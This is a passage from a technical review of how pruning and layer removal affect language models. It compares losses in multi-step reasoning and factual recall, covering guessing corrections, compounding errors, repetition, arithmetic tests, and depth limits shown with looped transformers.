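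Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models*, measured the same effect after a real width cut. They deleted 23% of the MLP neurons in every layer of the same 7B model, calibrating on its own traces, and tested it before any further training:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Thinking tokens before | Thinking tokens after |
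|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 85.7 | 386 | 799 |
| MATH-500 | 92.9 | 89.8 | 3,274 | 3,780 |
| AIME 2024 | 55.8 | 42.3 | 12,781 | 16,497 |
| AIME 2025 | 43.1 | 28.8 | 14,318 | 17,321 |

On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 2 points while the thinking doubled in length. Almost all the extra text was in solutions that finished normally, so the model spent more tokens on problems it could still solve. On AIME, more attempts reached the 32,768-token limit.

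The longer outputs can cancel out the computation saved by pruning. Jing and colleagues estimate that the pruned model uses about 82% as much computation per token as the original, excluding attention, which they didn't prune. Multiplying by the number of tokens gives about 94% of the original's computation on MATH-500, 102% on AIME and 169% on GSM8K. The pruned model still needs less memory, but on the school arithmetic in GSM8K it uses more computation and gets slightly worse answers.

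Jing and colleagues then trained the pruned model to prefer short correct solutions, using almost 4,000 problems and about 400 training steps. This shortened its reasoning on GSM8K to 277 tokens but lowered its accuracy by another 3.8 points. The same training shortened the unpruned model's reasoning to 141 tokens.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from the model failing to stop. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) zeroed individual weights in the same 7B model without retraining it. On harder MATH-500 problems that the original model had solved, raising the share of zeros from 50% to 60% increased the share of attempts that never finished from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. At 60%, about two fifths of the unfinished traces already contained the correct answer, typically 13% of the way through,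 but the model kept writing until it ran out of tokens, often repeating or correcting itself. In a separate test on AIME 2025, quadrupling the token limit left accuracy nearly unchanged, with at most three more correct traces in any setting.

Removing layers causes similar repetition. Wang and colleagues counted the outputs in which the same long sequence appeared at least ten times. For Qwen3-8B, the share of such outputs rose from 10% to 40% after they used block influence to choose and remove one layer, and to 100% after they removed two. Penalising repeated tokens during generation lowered accuracy further. Recovery training on traces brought the share of looping outputs close to zero, but accuracy remained well below the original. In one example, the pruned s1.1-7B stopped repeating a line of arithmetic and worked through the problem in an orderly way, but still gave the wrong answer.

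## Is reasoning more fragile than knowledge, or only tested more strictly?

Pruned models usually lose more of their score on mathematics than on exam questions. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of seven compression methods, calls this a "knowledge bias", meaning that factual recall largely survives compression while multi-step reasoning degrades. But every test in its knowledge score is multiple choice, while two of its three reasoning tests require a written solution, so some of the gap could come from the test format.

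### Guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If a guess is right with probability $c$, the model's score is

$$s = k + (1-k)\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

Corrected for guessing, retention is $(s'-c)/(s-c)$, where $s'$ is the student's score, $s$ is the teacher's, and $c$ is the score expected from random guessing. MMLU questions have four options, so $c$ is 25%. The shallower Llama student scored 58.7 to its teacher's 65.3, so the correction lowers its retention from 90% to 33.7/40.3, or 84%. The narrower student's retention drops from 93% to 88%. GSM8K answers are numbers that a model can hardly guess, so retention there stays at 35% for the shallower student and 85% for the narrower one.

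After correcting for guessing, the shallower student still retains almost 50 points less of its arithmetic than of its exam knowledge. The narrower student's gap shrinks from 8 points to 3, which is less than the standard error of its GSM8K retention (about 4 points), so there is no clear sign that it lost more arithmetic than exam knowledge.

The correction matters more after heavier damage. Von Rad and colleagues tested Wanda and SparseGPT, two methods that set individual weights to zero. They zeroed half the weights, either anywhere in a matrix or in a fixed pattern of two out of every four. They also tested a narrower student of Qwen2.5-7B made with LRC, the method that learns projections to a smaller hidden size. The table gives retention calculated from their scores and from those of Sreenivas and colleagues:

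| Model | MMLU | MMLU, corrected | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallower Llama student | 90% | 84% | 35% | |
| Narrower Llama student | 93% | 88% | 85% | |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SparseGPT | 79% | 64% | 48% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wanda | 66% | 43% | 25% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SparseGPT, two of four | 46% | 9% | 12% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wanda, two of four | 45% | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LRC student | 90% | 85% | 74% | 21% |

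With Wanda's two-of-four pattern, Llama scored 27.6 on MMLU, barely above chance. Without a correction for chance, it appears to have kept 45% of its knowledge on that test, and 61% on average across all five knowledge tests. With the correction, its losses in exam knowledge and arithmetic are almost equal.

Guessing also inflates one of the reasoning scores. GPQA has four options, so guessing would score about 25. The unpruned Llama scored 33.3, and the four pruned versions scored between 22 and 25. The pruned versions had no measurable ability left on this test, but their retention is 67% to 74% when it isn't corrected for guessing. Von Rad and colleagues say GPQA appears robust because of its format.

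In the last two columns, the LRC student kept 74% of its teacher's GSM8K score but 21% of its MATH-500 score, although both tests require written mathematics. Correcting for guessing does not explain this difference. The gap between these two reasoning tests is far larger than the gap between GSM8K and MMLU, so an average "reasoning" score depends heavily on how hard the chosen tests are.

The formula is also approximate. A model that can rule out two of the four options will get half of those questions right, and the formula counts this partial knowledge as knowing some of the answers outright. Corrected retention may therefore still overstate how much a damaged model retains.

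### Small errors over many steps

A written solution usually fails if any of its steps is wrong. If step $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ and errors are independent, the chance of getting all $n$ steps right is

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, it solves the whole problem about 90% of the time. If pruning lowers the accuracy of each step to 95%, that falls to about 60%. A 4% loss in accuracy on each step therefore reduces accuracy on the whole problem by about a third.

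The same reasoning can be applied in reverse to the Llama students. If a GSM8K problem takes five equally difficult steps, the teacher's score of 48.6 implies an accuracy of 86.6% per step, the shallower student's 16.8 implies 70.0%, and the narrower student's 41.2 implies 83.7%. The shallower student therefore retains 81% of the teacher's accuracy per step, and the narrower one retains 97%. Since 81% is close to the shallower student's corrected retention of 84% on MMLU, compounding alone could explain why it lost so much more on GSM8K than on MMLU. Compounding cannot explain the difference between the two students, because they were tested on the same problems.

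This is only an illustration, because nobody measured the accuracy of the steps, and the independence assumption is doubtful. Errors tend to cluster in the problems a model finds hard. A model that makes no mistakes on 80% of problems and gets only 75% of the steps right on the others has an average accuracy of 95% per step, but it solves 81% of ten-step problems, compared with 60% if errors were independent. Self-correction also weakens the effect. If a model with 95% accuracy per step corrects half its errors, its success rate over ten steps rises to 78%. But pruning may damage the ability to detect errors, or leave the model repeating itself until it runs out of tokens. Either would make long solutions fail more often than the formula predicts.

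Longer answers tend to be wrong more often. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025), an unpruned 70B Llama model trained on the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 solved 88.9% of the AIME problems it answered most briefly and 11.1% of those it answered at greatest length. Each group contained nine problems, 30% of the total. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to write more about harder problems.

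*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports a more direct test, in which layers were removed from Llama 2 70B to see whether the damage came from the loss of reasoning or from the need to generate many tokens. When the model had to write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, accuracy stayed roughly flat at first as layers were removed. Accuracy fell immediately on GSM8K, and also on HellaSwag, which requires no writing. Errors therefore do not build up merely because an answer is long.

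This is weaker evidence against errors compounding across steps that depend on each other. An MMLU question may need only one fact, so a mistake in the written reasoning may not change the chosen answer, whereas a wrong subtotal in GSM8K usually makes the final answer wrong. Writing out the reasoning had also lowered the unpruned model's MMLU score from about 69% to 43%, which left less room for a further fall. Compounding is still not the whole explanation, because Shrestha and colleagues found losses in simple arithmetic even when the model had to produce only one token.

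### Recognising an answer and producing one

When a multiple-choice test is scored by comparing the probabilities of the options, the right answer only has to be more probable than three others, not every other token in the vocabulary. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*. They removed layers at different depths from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, then scored the same MMLU questions by comparing option probabilities and by having the models generate an answer. When they compared probabilities, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the models had to generate an answer, removing middle or deep layers also lowered accuracy substantially.

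The questions were identical, so their subject cannot explain the difference. The result seems to conflict with the flat MMLU scores of Llama 2 70B, which also had to generate its answers. That model is much larger and has more layers, which may be why removing some did not lower its scores.

#### When the scoring program misses the answer

A generated answer also has to be in a form that the scoring program recognises. In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025) compared scoring methods on 100 GSM8K problems. Human graders gave Llama 3.1 8B a score of 81, while a widely used testing program, lm-evaluation-harness, gave it 22. For SmolLM2, a 1.7B model, the scores were 43 and 18. The gap also appeared on a set of multiple-choice science questions, where the graders gave Llama 82 and the program gave it 51.

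Retention is unaffected if the original and pruned models lose the same share of points this way, but pruning can make answers harder to read. Von Rad and colleagues zeroed about 10% of Llama 3.1 8B's weights, limiting the pruning to the attention, the MLPs, the first half of the layers or the second half. Knowledge retention stayed at 93% or higher, while reasoning retention fell to between 10% and 21%. They conclude that reasoning collapses wherever the model is pruned.

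Another probable cause is that many responses contained no answer that the program could read. If the reasoning average covers the same three tests as their main results, accuracy on GPQA cannot have been above about 12% in three of the four cases. A model that had lost only its ability to reason would still score about 25%, the result of picking letters at random. Reasoning retention was also far lower than the 40% to 48% they measured after zeroing half of all the weights, which is hard to explain as a loss of ability.

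#### Facts without options

The instruction model of Ding and colleagues scored 29.4 before pruning on PopQA, whose questions are not multiple-choice. After a 20% cut, the average score was 16.4 for the four methods that remove layers, a loss of 44%, and 13.0 for the two that reduce width, a loss of 56%. These losses are close to the 44% and 50% that the reasoning model lost on its tests.

The table compares average losses on several kinds of test. The corrected row uses a guessing score of 35.7, the average across the seven classification tests, three with two answer options and four with four.

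| Test | 20%, depth | 20%, width | 40%, depth | 40%, width | 60%, depth | 60%, width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 10% | 13% | 25% | 31% | 41% | 44% |
| Classification, corrected | 20% | 25% | 48% | 59% | 79% | 84% |
| PopQA | 44% | 56% | 63% | 72% | 79% | 85% |
| All reasoning tests | 44% | 50% | 85% | 78% | 94% | 95% |
| MATH-500 alone | 28% | 22% | 96% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

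At 20%, most of the apparent difference between knowledge and reasoning disappears when the model has to produce the fact itself. Subtracting the points available from guessing on GPQA would raise the reasoning losses at 20% to about 51% and 58%, still close to the losses on PopQA. The models even lost a larger share of their facts than of their competition mathematics on MATH-500, which reverses the usual order.

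At 40% reduction, the models cut in depth lost nearly all of their MATH-500 score and less than two thirds of their PopQA score. Among the models cut in width, the benchmark with the larger loss depended on the method. SliceGPT models lost 60% of their MATH-500 score and 77% of their PopQA score, while LLM-Pruner models lost all of their MATH-500 score and 67% of their PopQA score.

However, the fact and mathematics results come from different sibling models, and the instruction model's longer recovery training could make its losses look smaller. The choice of recovery data could have the opposite effect, because the reasoning model trained on worked solutions, which its tests required, while the instruction model trained on general instructions, which would have re-taught few of the facts in PopQA.

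Coding and factual recall can be compared within the instruction model alone. After a 20% cut, it lost an average of 23% of its HumanEval score with depth reduction and 22% with width reduction. These losses were about half as large as those on PopQA, or smaller. However, HumanEval was the more lenient test, because Ding and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of ten programs passed. The choice of layers to remove could also reverse which score fell more. Ranking layers by gradients preserved 96% of the HumanEval score and 52% of the PopQA score, while ranking them by perplexity preserved 51% and 73%. Which ability looks more fragile therefore depends partly on what the pruning method was set up to preserve.

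Calibration data has a similar influence. When von Rad and colleagues replaced web text with training questions from GSM8K, MATH and a science test, the GSM8K score of Llama 3.1 8B after SparseGPT rose from 36.9 to 55, or from 48% to 72% of the original model's score. They suggest that developers have in effect optimised compression for multiple-choice knowledge tests, because developers usually report those tests. The gain may be smaller on other mathematics, because some of the new calibration data came from GSM8K's own training questions.

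### Studies in which facts go first

Earlier work had found that pruning harms factual recall before other abilities. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) studied older models, Meta's OPT and first-generation LLaMA, with 13 to 33 billion parameters. They used SparseGPT to zero a growing share of the weights without retraining. For each test, they recorded the share they could zero before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

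| What the model had to do | Weights they could zero |
|---|---|
| Recall a fact | 30–40% |
| Find the fact in a supplied passage | 50–60% |
| Give a false answer from a passage instead of the true one | 70% |
| Infer a rule from 32 examples with numbers | 60–70% |

In the first three rows, the model wrote a short answer, and only an exact match counted as correct. Because the answer format was the same, the main difference between the rows was whether the model had to supply the fact from memory. This comparison is better controlled than one between MMLU and GSM8K.

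However, none of these tasks requires a long solution, and finding an answer in a passage is closer to copying than to mathematics. Guessing also raises the scores in the last row, because two of its three tests have only two possible answers. If a model's accuracy on such a test falls from 80% to 76%, it has lost 5% of its score but 13% of its margin over the 50% expected from guessing.

Jin and colleagues found the same order in separately trained OPT models. Factual recall was more than 5% lower in the 13B model than in the 30B model, but even the 6.7B model was within 5% of the 30B model when given a passage to read. They conjecture that storing more facts takes more parameters, while a small set of parameters may hold a general procedure for learning from examples. Their experiments do not test this explanation directly. They did find that zeroing 60% of the MLP weights in LLaMA-13B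 harmed recall more than zeroing 60% of the attention weights, while both did similar harm to the model's ability to infer a rule.

Two years later, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about reasoning models. They used SparseGPT to prune the 70B Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They tested knowledge with 100 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining several facts, and gave the model no documents. They scored the answers by F1, which gives partial credit for matching words. They tested reasoning with the 30 AIME problems, a set of logic puzzles, and Temporal Sequences, in which the model reads a person's timetable and works out when they were free.

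| Weights zeroed | AIME 2024 | Temporal Sequences | MuSiQue, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 100.0 | 21.8 |
| 30% | 63.3 | 99.6 | 21.4 |
| 40% | 56.7 | 98.8 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 26.7 | 97.2 | 12.8 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 95.6 | 6.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of weights affects knowledge more than reasoning, because MuSiQue scores collapse between 30% and 40% and AIME scores only later. This holds at 40%, where the model had lost over a third of its MuSiQue score but only two AIME problems. At 50%, however, it had lost more of its AIME score (58%) than of its MuSiQue score (42%). These are single runs on small tests, but averages over three runs at 50% also show a larger loss on AIME.

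The number of weights also doesn't fully explain the loss of facts. When they used a method called GPTQ to store each of the same model's weights in three bits, without removing any, its MuSiQue score fell by 45% and its AIME score by 29%.

The researchers also gave two smaller models relevant passages for the MuSiQue questions. The 7B Qwen model's F1 rose from 3.6 to 13.5, above the 11.0 that the 32B version scored without passages. They take this as evidence that the smaller model had lost knowledge but not the ability to combine facts. But the 32B model was not tested with the passages, so the comparison does not show whether it combines facts better than the 7B model.

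Knowledge and reasoning can't be simply ranked by fragility, because some reasoning is much more robust than either factual recall or hard mathematics. With 60% of its weights set to zero, the model solved no AIME problems and answered no MuSiQue questions exactly. It still got 95.6% of the timetable questions in Temporal Sequences right, where guessing would have scored 25%.

### What a fair test would hold equal

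The evidence suggests that when pruning removes a large share of a model's layers, its ability to solve hard problems in many steps falls further than its factual recall, even if it has to write its answers in both cases. The best support for this is the 40% depth cut by Ding and colleagues, and it comes from two differently trained models. Factual recall can suffer more after mild cuts and after some large cuts in width, so the evidence does not support the general claim that pruning harms reasoning more than knowledge.

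A fair test would use the same pruned model and the same recovery data to compare knowledge and reasoning. Factual questions and reasoning problems would both require short written answers, and people or a reliable program would check them in the same way. The unpruned model would score equally well on both, so that neither started closer to the limit of its ability. The token limit would be high enough for pruned models, which often write longer traces. None of these studies meets all these conditions.

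The problems would also state every fact they require and range in length from one step to ten or more. Researchers could then measure the pruned model's accuracy on a single step and use it to predict the score on longer problems. If the model failed longer problems at the predicted rate, compounding errors would be enough to explain the loss. If it failed more often, it would also have trouble connecting the steps, for example by failing to carry an intermediate result forward.

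## Why does removing layers damage multi-step work?

Shrestha and colleagues looked for the damage by removing one layer at a time from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have 32 each. Without retraining the model after each removal, they tested it on GSM8K, HumanEval+ and XSUM, a news summarisation benchmark.

Some layers were nearly dispensable, including early ones in Qwen and some of the deeper ones in Llama. Removing one of certain other layers made the GSM8K and HumanEval+ scores fall sharply, even though 27 or 31 layers remained. The layers that mattered most differed between models and between mathematics and code. For arithmetic, they were near the middle of Llama and deeper in Qwen. Summaries hardly suffered, except where losing a layer disrupted the model's writing in general.

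Disrupted writing does not explain most of the sharp drops in test scores. Shrestha and colleagues measured how often the models repeated four-token sequences and how similar their answers were to one another. Removing Qwen's layer 2 both raised repetition and lowered scores, but the text remained largely intact near most of the sharp drops in Qwen and Llama. Removing layer 24 from Mistral sharply raised repetition without lowering scores, because the model gave a valid answer and then kept rambling.

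Repetition matters more in models that write long reasoning traces. In one MATH-500 example from Wang and colleagues, a pruned reasoning model found the correct candidate early, then kept rechecking the same invalid cases without settling on an answer.

### Arithmetic in a single prediction

Many of the wrong solutions were orderly but contained simple miscalculations. In one problem, the pruned model had to work out how many eggs Gary collects in a week from 32 chickens that each lay 6 eggs a day. It correctly planned to multiply 32 by 6 and the result by 7, but it gave 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, then 364 × 7 as 2,448 instead of 2,548.

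Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic separately from writing, using 200 short problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" They counted a problem as solved if, among the ten digits, the model gave the correct one the highest probability as the first token of the answer. Removing one layer near the middle of Llama lowered accuracy substantially.

A low score on this test cannot come from incoherent writing, because the model makes only one prediction, from a prompt that contains none of its own text. It cannot repeat itself, build on an earlier mistake or put the answer in a form that the scoring program misses. The correct digit only has to score higher than the other nine. The test is still demanding because the model has to add 7 and 5 and subtract 6 from the result in one pass through its layers, without writing down the 12. A wrong answer could mean that it added incorrectly, or that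 it added correctly but lost the 12 before subtracting.

Shrestha and colleagues also removed seven of Qwen's 28 layers and tested the same kind of arithmetic with and without a written answer. The table includes a bracket test, described below.

| Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Unpruned | Seven layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, one predicted token | 96% | 37% |
| Arithmetic, written answer | 80% | 22% |
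| Supplying a missing bracket | 85% | 40% |

Errors do build up during writing, but on these short problems almost all of the loss from pruning appeared in a single prediction. Pruning lowered accuracy by 59 points when the model wrote nothing and by 58 when it wrote an answer. Having to write the answer lowered accuracy by 16 points for the unpruned model and 15 for the pruned one. In tests on three model families, removing a quarter of the layers reduced average single-token accuracy from 72.5% to 29%, where guessing would score about 10%.

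### Brackets and wrong reasoning

Writing code also requires small calculations. To close brackets correctly, a model has to track which ones are open and which opened last. One pruned model wrote `arr[n - 1 - i)`, closing a square bracket with a round one, which makes the program invalid. Removing layer 23 from Qwen sharply increased unbalanced brackets, while removing some layers from Mistral led to other formatting errors that stopped the code from running.

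These counts came from programs the models wrote, which differ in length and difficulty. Shrestha and colleagues therefore built a controlled test of 200 Python expressions, each missing only its final closing bracket. With seven layers removed, Qwen chose the right bracket 40% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three kinds of bracket.

Failures in arithmetic and brackets limit what a pruned model can do in mathematics and code, but they account for only part of its losses. Shrestha and colleagues took 100 wrong GSM8K solutions from the unpruned Qwen and 100 from the version with seven layers removed, after recovery training, and had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify the errors. Wrong reasoning accounted for 67 of the unpruned model's errors and 66 of the pruned model's, while purely arithmetic errors rose from 14 to 23. They conclude that calculation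 causes a larger share of failures after pruning.

The nearly equal counts of reasoning errors are easy to misread, because the pruned model got far more problems wrong. Qwen solved 89.4% of GSM8K before pruning and 29.4% after pruning and retraining. Applying the error shares to those scores gives a rough picture of every 100 problems:

| Outcome | Unpruned | Pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|
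| Solved | 89 | 29 |
| Wrong reasoning only | 7 | 47 |
| Wrong arithmetic only | 1 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 4 |
| Right answer in an unreadable form | 2 | 4 |

About two thirds of the additional failures after pruning involved wrong reasoning with correct arithmetic, and just under a third involved an arithmetic error. These shares are approximate because the samples are small and a model classified the failures. Still, pruning damaged the planning of solutions more often than calculation alone.

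### Is there a minimum number of layers?

He and colleagues tested models on GSM8K after removing progressively more layers. They used ReplaceMe, which replaces a run of consecutive layers with one matrix, and LLM-Streamline, which in this study replaces the run with one trained transformer layer. The unpruned scores below come from Shrestha and colleagues and from Sreenivas and colleagues, who used somewhat different test set-ups.

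| Model | Method | Unpruned | 28 layers | 26 | 24 | 22 | 20 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | ReplaceMe | 79 | 63 | 49 | 14 | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | ReplaceMe | 89 | | 59 | 29 | 4 | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | LLM-Streamline | 49 | | 41 | | | 24 | 9 |

The instruction-tuned Llama's score fell 14 points when it was cut from 28 to 26 layers, and another 35 when it was cut from 26 to 24. He et al. describe this as a threshold beyond which multi-step reasoning declines sharply. They attribute it mainly to such reasoning requiring depth, which limits how many layers a model can lose.

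The steep fall in scores doesn't occur at a fixed number of layers. The instruction-tuned Llama kept 18% of its score with 24 layers, while the base Llama, which started with a lower score, kept about half of it with only 20. The base model's replacement layer included attention, which ReplaceMe's matrix lacks. Shrestha and colleagues also cut the instruction-tuned Llama to 24 layers, and after modest retraining it scored 60, compared with 14 for ReplaceMe.

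The choice of layers also matters. Shrestha and colleagues removed seven layers from Qwen in three different ways, leaving 21 each time, and retrained each version in the same way. The model scored 14 when they removed the last seven layers, 29 when they chose layers by block influence, and 52 when they repeatedly removed the layer whose removal lowered a benchmark score least. A threshold therefore depends on the model and the method of cutting, and can't be predicted from the number of layers alone.

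### A late drop in uncertainty

He and colleagues also examined how predictions form inside a shallow student. At any layer, a researcher can apply the model's final output matrix to the vector in the residual stream and get a provisional probability for every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the prediction still is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If Canberra has a probability of 0.70, Sydney 0.25 and Oslo 0.05, the entropy is 0.75. It would be 1.10 if the three were equally likely, and 0 if one were certain.

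He et al. compared an LLM-Streamline student of 5.4 billion parameters (20 layers) with its teacher, the base Llama 3.1 8B. The teacher's entropy fell smoothly in several stages through the layers. The student's entropy stayed high for more than 80% of its depth, then plunged in the last three layers, where the vectors for different tokens also suddenly became more alike. He et al. conclude that the student has to make a decision in a few layers that the teacher reaches gradually, and that it confuses tokens while doing so.

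The late drop in entropy fits the idea that a shallow student has too few layers for intermediate steps, but the evidence is limited. It comes from one teacher, one student and a handful of text samples, and does not link the drop to particular wrong answers. The late drop may also be a direct result of removing layers. If LLM-Streamline removed the layers in which the teacher's entropy was dropping, the few layers after them would have to produce the whole drop, whether or not the text required reasoning.

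### Following a chain of assignments

The number of layers a calculation needs depends on how many of its steps have to wait for an earlier result. Suppose a prompt contains eight assignments,

$$a=7,\quad b=a,\quad c=b,\quad d=c,\quad e=d,\quad f=e,\quad g=f,\quad h=g$$

and asks for the value of $h$. Assume that each variable's token already holds the right-hand side of its own assignment, so the token for $h$ holds $g$. In each layer, attention can then copy whatever another token held at the end of the previous layer.

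A model could follow the chain one hop per layer, replacing $g$ with $f$, then $f$ with $e$, and so on. Counting the assignment that $h$ starts with, it would make eight hops and reach 7 after seven layers. It could also update all the variables at the same time and double the distance in each layer:

| Layers used | Token for $h$, one hop per layer | Token for $h$, doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $g$ | $g$ |
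| 1 | $f$ | $f$ |
| 2 | $e$ | $d$ |
| 3 | $d$ | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | |

With doubling, in layer 1 the token for $h$ copies $f$ from the token for $g$, and the token for $f$ copies $d$ from the token for $e$. In layer 2, the token for $h$ looks up $f$ and finds $d$. By the end of that layer, the token for $d$ has reached 7 in the same way, so in layer 3 the token for $h$ looks up $d$ and finds 7.

To follow a chain of $n$ assignments, a model that moves one hop per layer needs $n-1$ layers, while a model that doubles its reach with each layer needs $\log_2 n$, rounded up. For 1,000 assignments, the first method would take 999 layers and the second would take 10. Losing one layer would halve the longest chain a model could follow by doubling, but would shorten it by only one assignment if the model moved one hop at a time.

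### What extra depth makes possible

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that transformers can use this kind of doubling on a harder problem. Given a set of points and the links between them, the model has to decide whether there is a route from one point to another. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ be true if there is a route from $i$ to $j$ with at most $2^\ell$ links. Then

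$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \exists k:\; B_\ell(i,k) \wedge B_\ell(k,j)$$

In words, a long route exists if some midpoint $k$ joins two routes of half the length. In Merrill and Sabharwal's design, two layers carry out each doubling, and 18 others prepare the input and read off the result. A model with $d$ layers can therefore handle $n$ points if

$$18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil \le d$$

With 32 layers the limit is 128 points, with 28 it is 32, and with 24 it is 8. These limits are specific to this design, and another might handle more than 8 points with 24 layers. The design saves sequential steps by doing far more work in parallel, which requires roughly $n^3$ extra tokens as working space.

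Width is a poor substitute for depth on this problem. Merrill and Sabharwal show that, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a model with a fixed number of layers cannot solve it as inputs grow, even if the model's width grows as a power of the input length. Writing intermediate steps does not help either if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. They note, however, that width may matter more for tasks that depend on knowledge or split easily into parallel parts.

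Such proofs show what some choice of weights could achieve, but training might never find those weights. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained ordinary transformers on a task in which the model reads a series of rearrangements of five objects and gives their combined effect after each one. They varied the number of layers from 6 to 24 at a width of 512, and the width from 128 to 1,024 with 6 layers. For each shape, they took the best of several training runs and recorded the longest input, $n$, at which accuracy was still at least 95%. The results closely fitted two formulas, where $w$ is the width:

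$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8, \qquad n = 7.2\log_2 w - 41.7$$

The first formula gives a limit of about 55 rearrangements for a model with 12 layers and 313 for one with 24. In the second, doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 raises the limit only from 23 to 30. The task is an unusually favorable case for the argument, because the order of the rearrangements matters and every one affects the answer. Matching brackets up to a fixed depth of nesting is in the same family of problems, called regular languages, but much of ordinary mathematics and code requires less tracking.

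### Depth without extra parameters

Removing layers also removes parameters, so a shallower student might fail because it has too few parameters rather than too few sequential steps. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects with looped transformers, which pass the text through the same layers several times. A 4-layer model looped six times does as many sequential steps as a 24-layer model, with the parameters of only four layers.

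On purely sequential tasks, the number of layers a model ran in sequence, counting repeats, mattered far more than its number of weights. When the models had to add 32 three-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps, a 12-layer model scored 100%, a single-layer model scored 0%, and a single layer looped 12 times scored 99.6%.

In another task, the model had to jump backwards through a sequence of letters 32 times. For each jump, it had to find an earlier occurrence of the current letter and move to the letter after it. A model with six separate layers scored 99.6%, and a model with one layer looped six times scored 99.5%. A model that used one layer once scored 49.0%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Six layers are too few to make 32 jumps one at a time, so the six-layer and looped models must have learned to cover several jumps per layer, as in the doubling method.

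Saunshi and colleagues then trained general language models on 250 billion tokens of text. The full model had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. Closed-book questions require facts from memory, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The last column averages very simple tasks, including much shorter chains of assignments than the one above.

| Separate layers | Layers applied in total | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
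|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12, all looped twice | 24 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12, only the middle 4 looped | 24 | 11.0 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 56.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4, looped six times | 24 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Looping four layers six times raised the mathematics score from 9.7 to 24.8, which closed 77% of the gap to the full model, compared with 52% on closed-book questions. On the simple reasoning tasks, the looped model beat the full one with a sixth as many parameters in its layers. Saunshi and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends mainly on effective depth, the total number of layers applied, counting repeats, and that memorisation depends mainly on the number of parameters.

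The way a model reuses its layers also matters, so the division is not strict. When only the middle four of 12 layers were looped, the closed-book score came within 0.2 points of the full model's, with half the parameters in the layers. Looping all 12 layers helped mathematics most and facts least. The results still support the narrower claim that losing steps can lower a reasoning score even when the number of weights stays the same.

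The way layers learn to work together can matter as much as the number of layers. Saunshi and colleagues also trained an ordinary 24-layer model with an extra loss term that made successive blocks of four layers more alike, while keeping the blocks separate. The added term raised the model's score on word problems from 29.3 to 36.4, with almost no change in perplexity.

### Written steps and the plan behind them

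Language models can also compute sequentially by writing out steps, because each token they write becomes part of the input for the next pass through all the layers. A model could solve the chain of assignments by writing "h = g, g = f, f = e" and so on, with one easy lookup per step. Even a two-layer model could follow a very long chain this way if it made no mistakes. Merrill and Sabharwal's result about written steps covers only solutions whose length grows very slowly with the size of the problem. GSM8K solutions usually include a line for each operation, so having too few layers for the whole chain cannot by itself explain why a 24-layer model fails on them.

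This is a strong objection to explaining all the damage by depth, but experiments on small models trained from scratch answer part of it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-style models on artificial school mathematics problems with full written solutions. The problems describe quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, with the sentences in random order. All arithmetic is modulo 23 to keep the numbers small. Because they generated the problems themselves, they could rule out that the models had seen the test questions during training.

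A 16-layer model with a hidden size of 576 solved problems with longer solutions than a 4-layer model with a hidden size of 1,920 could, although the 4-layer model was twice as large. Both models could write out every step. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to planning that the model must do before it writes the first step. A problem may mention 20 quantities but require only seven, and the trained model almost always calculated only the required ones. They examined its internal vectors and found that it had already identified these quantities before it wrote anything.

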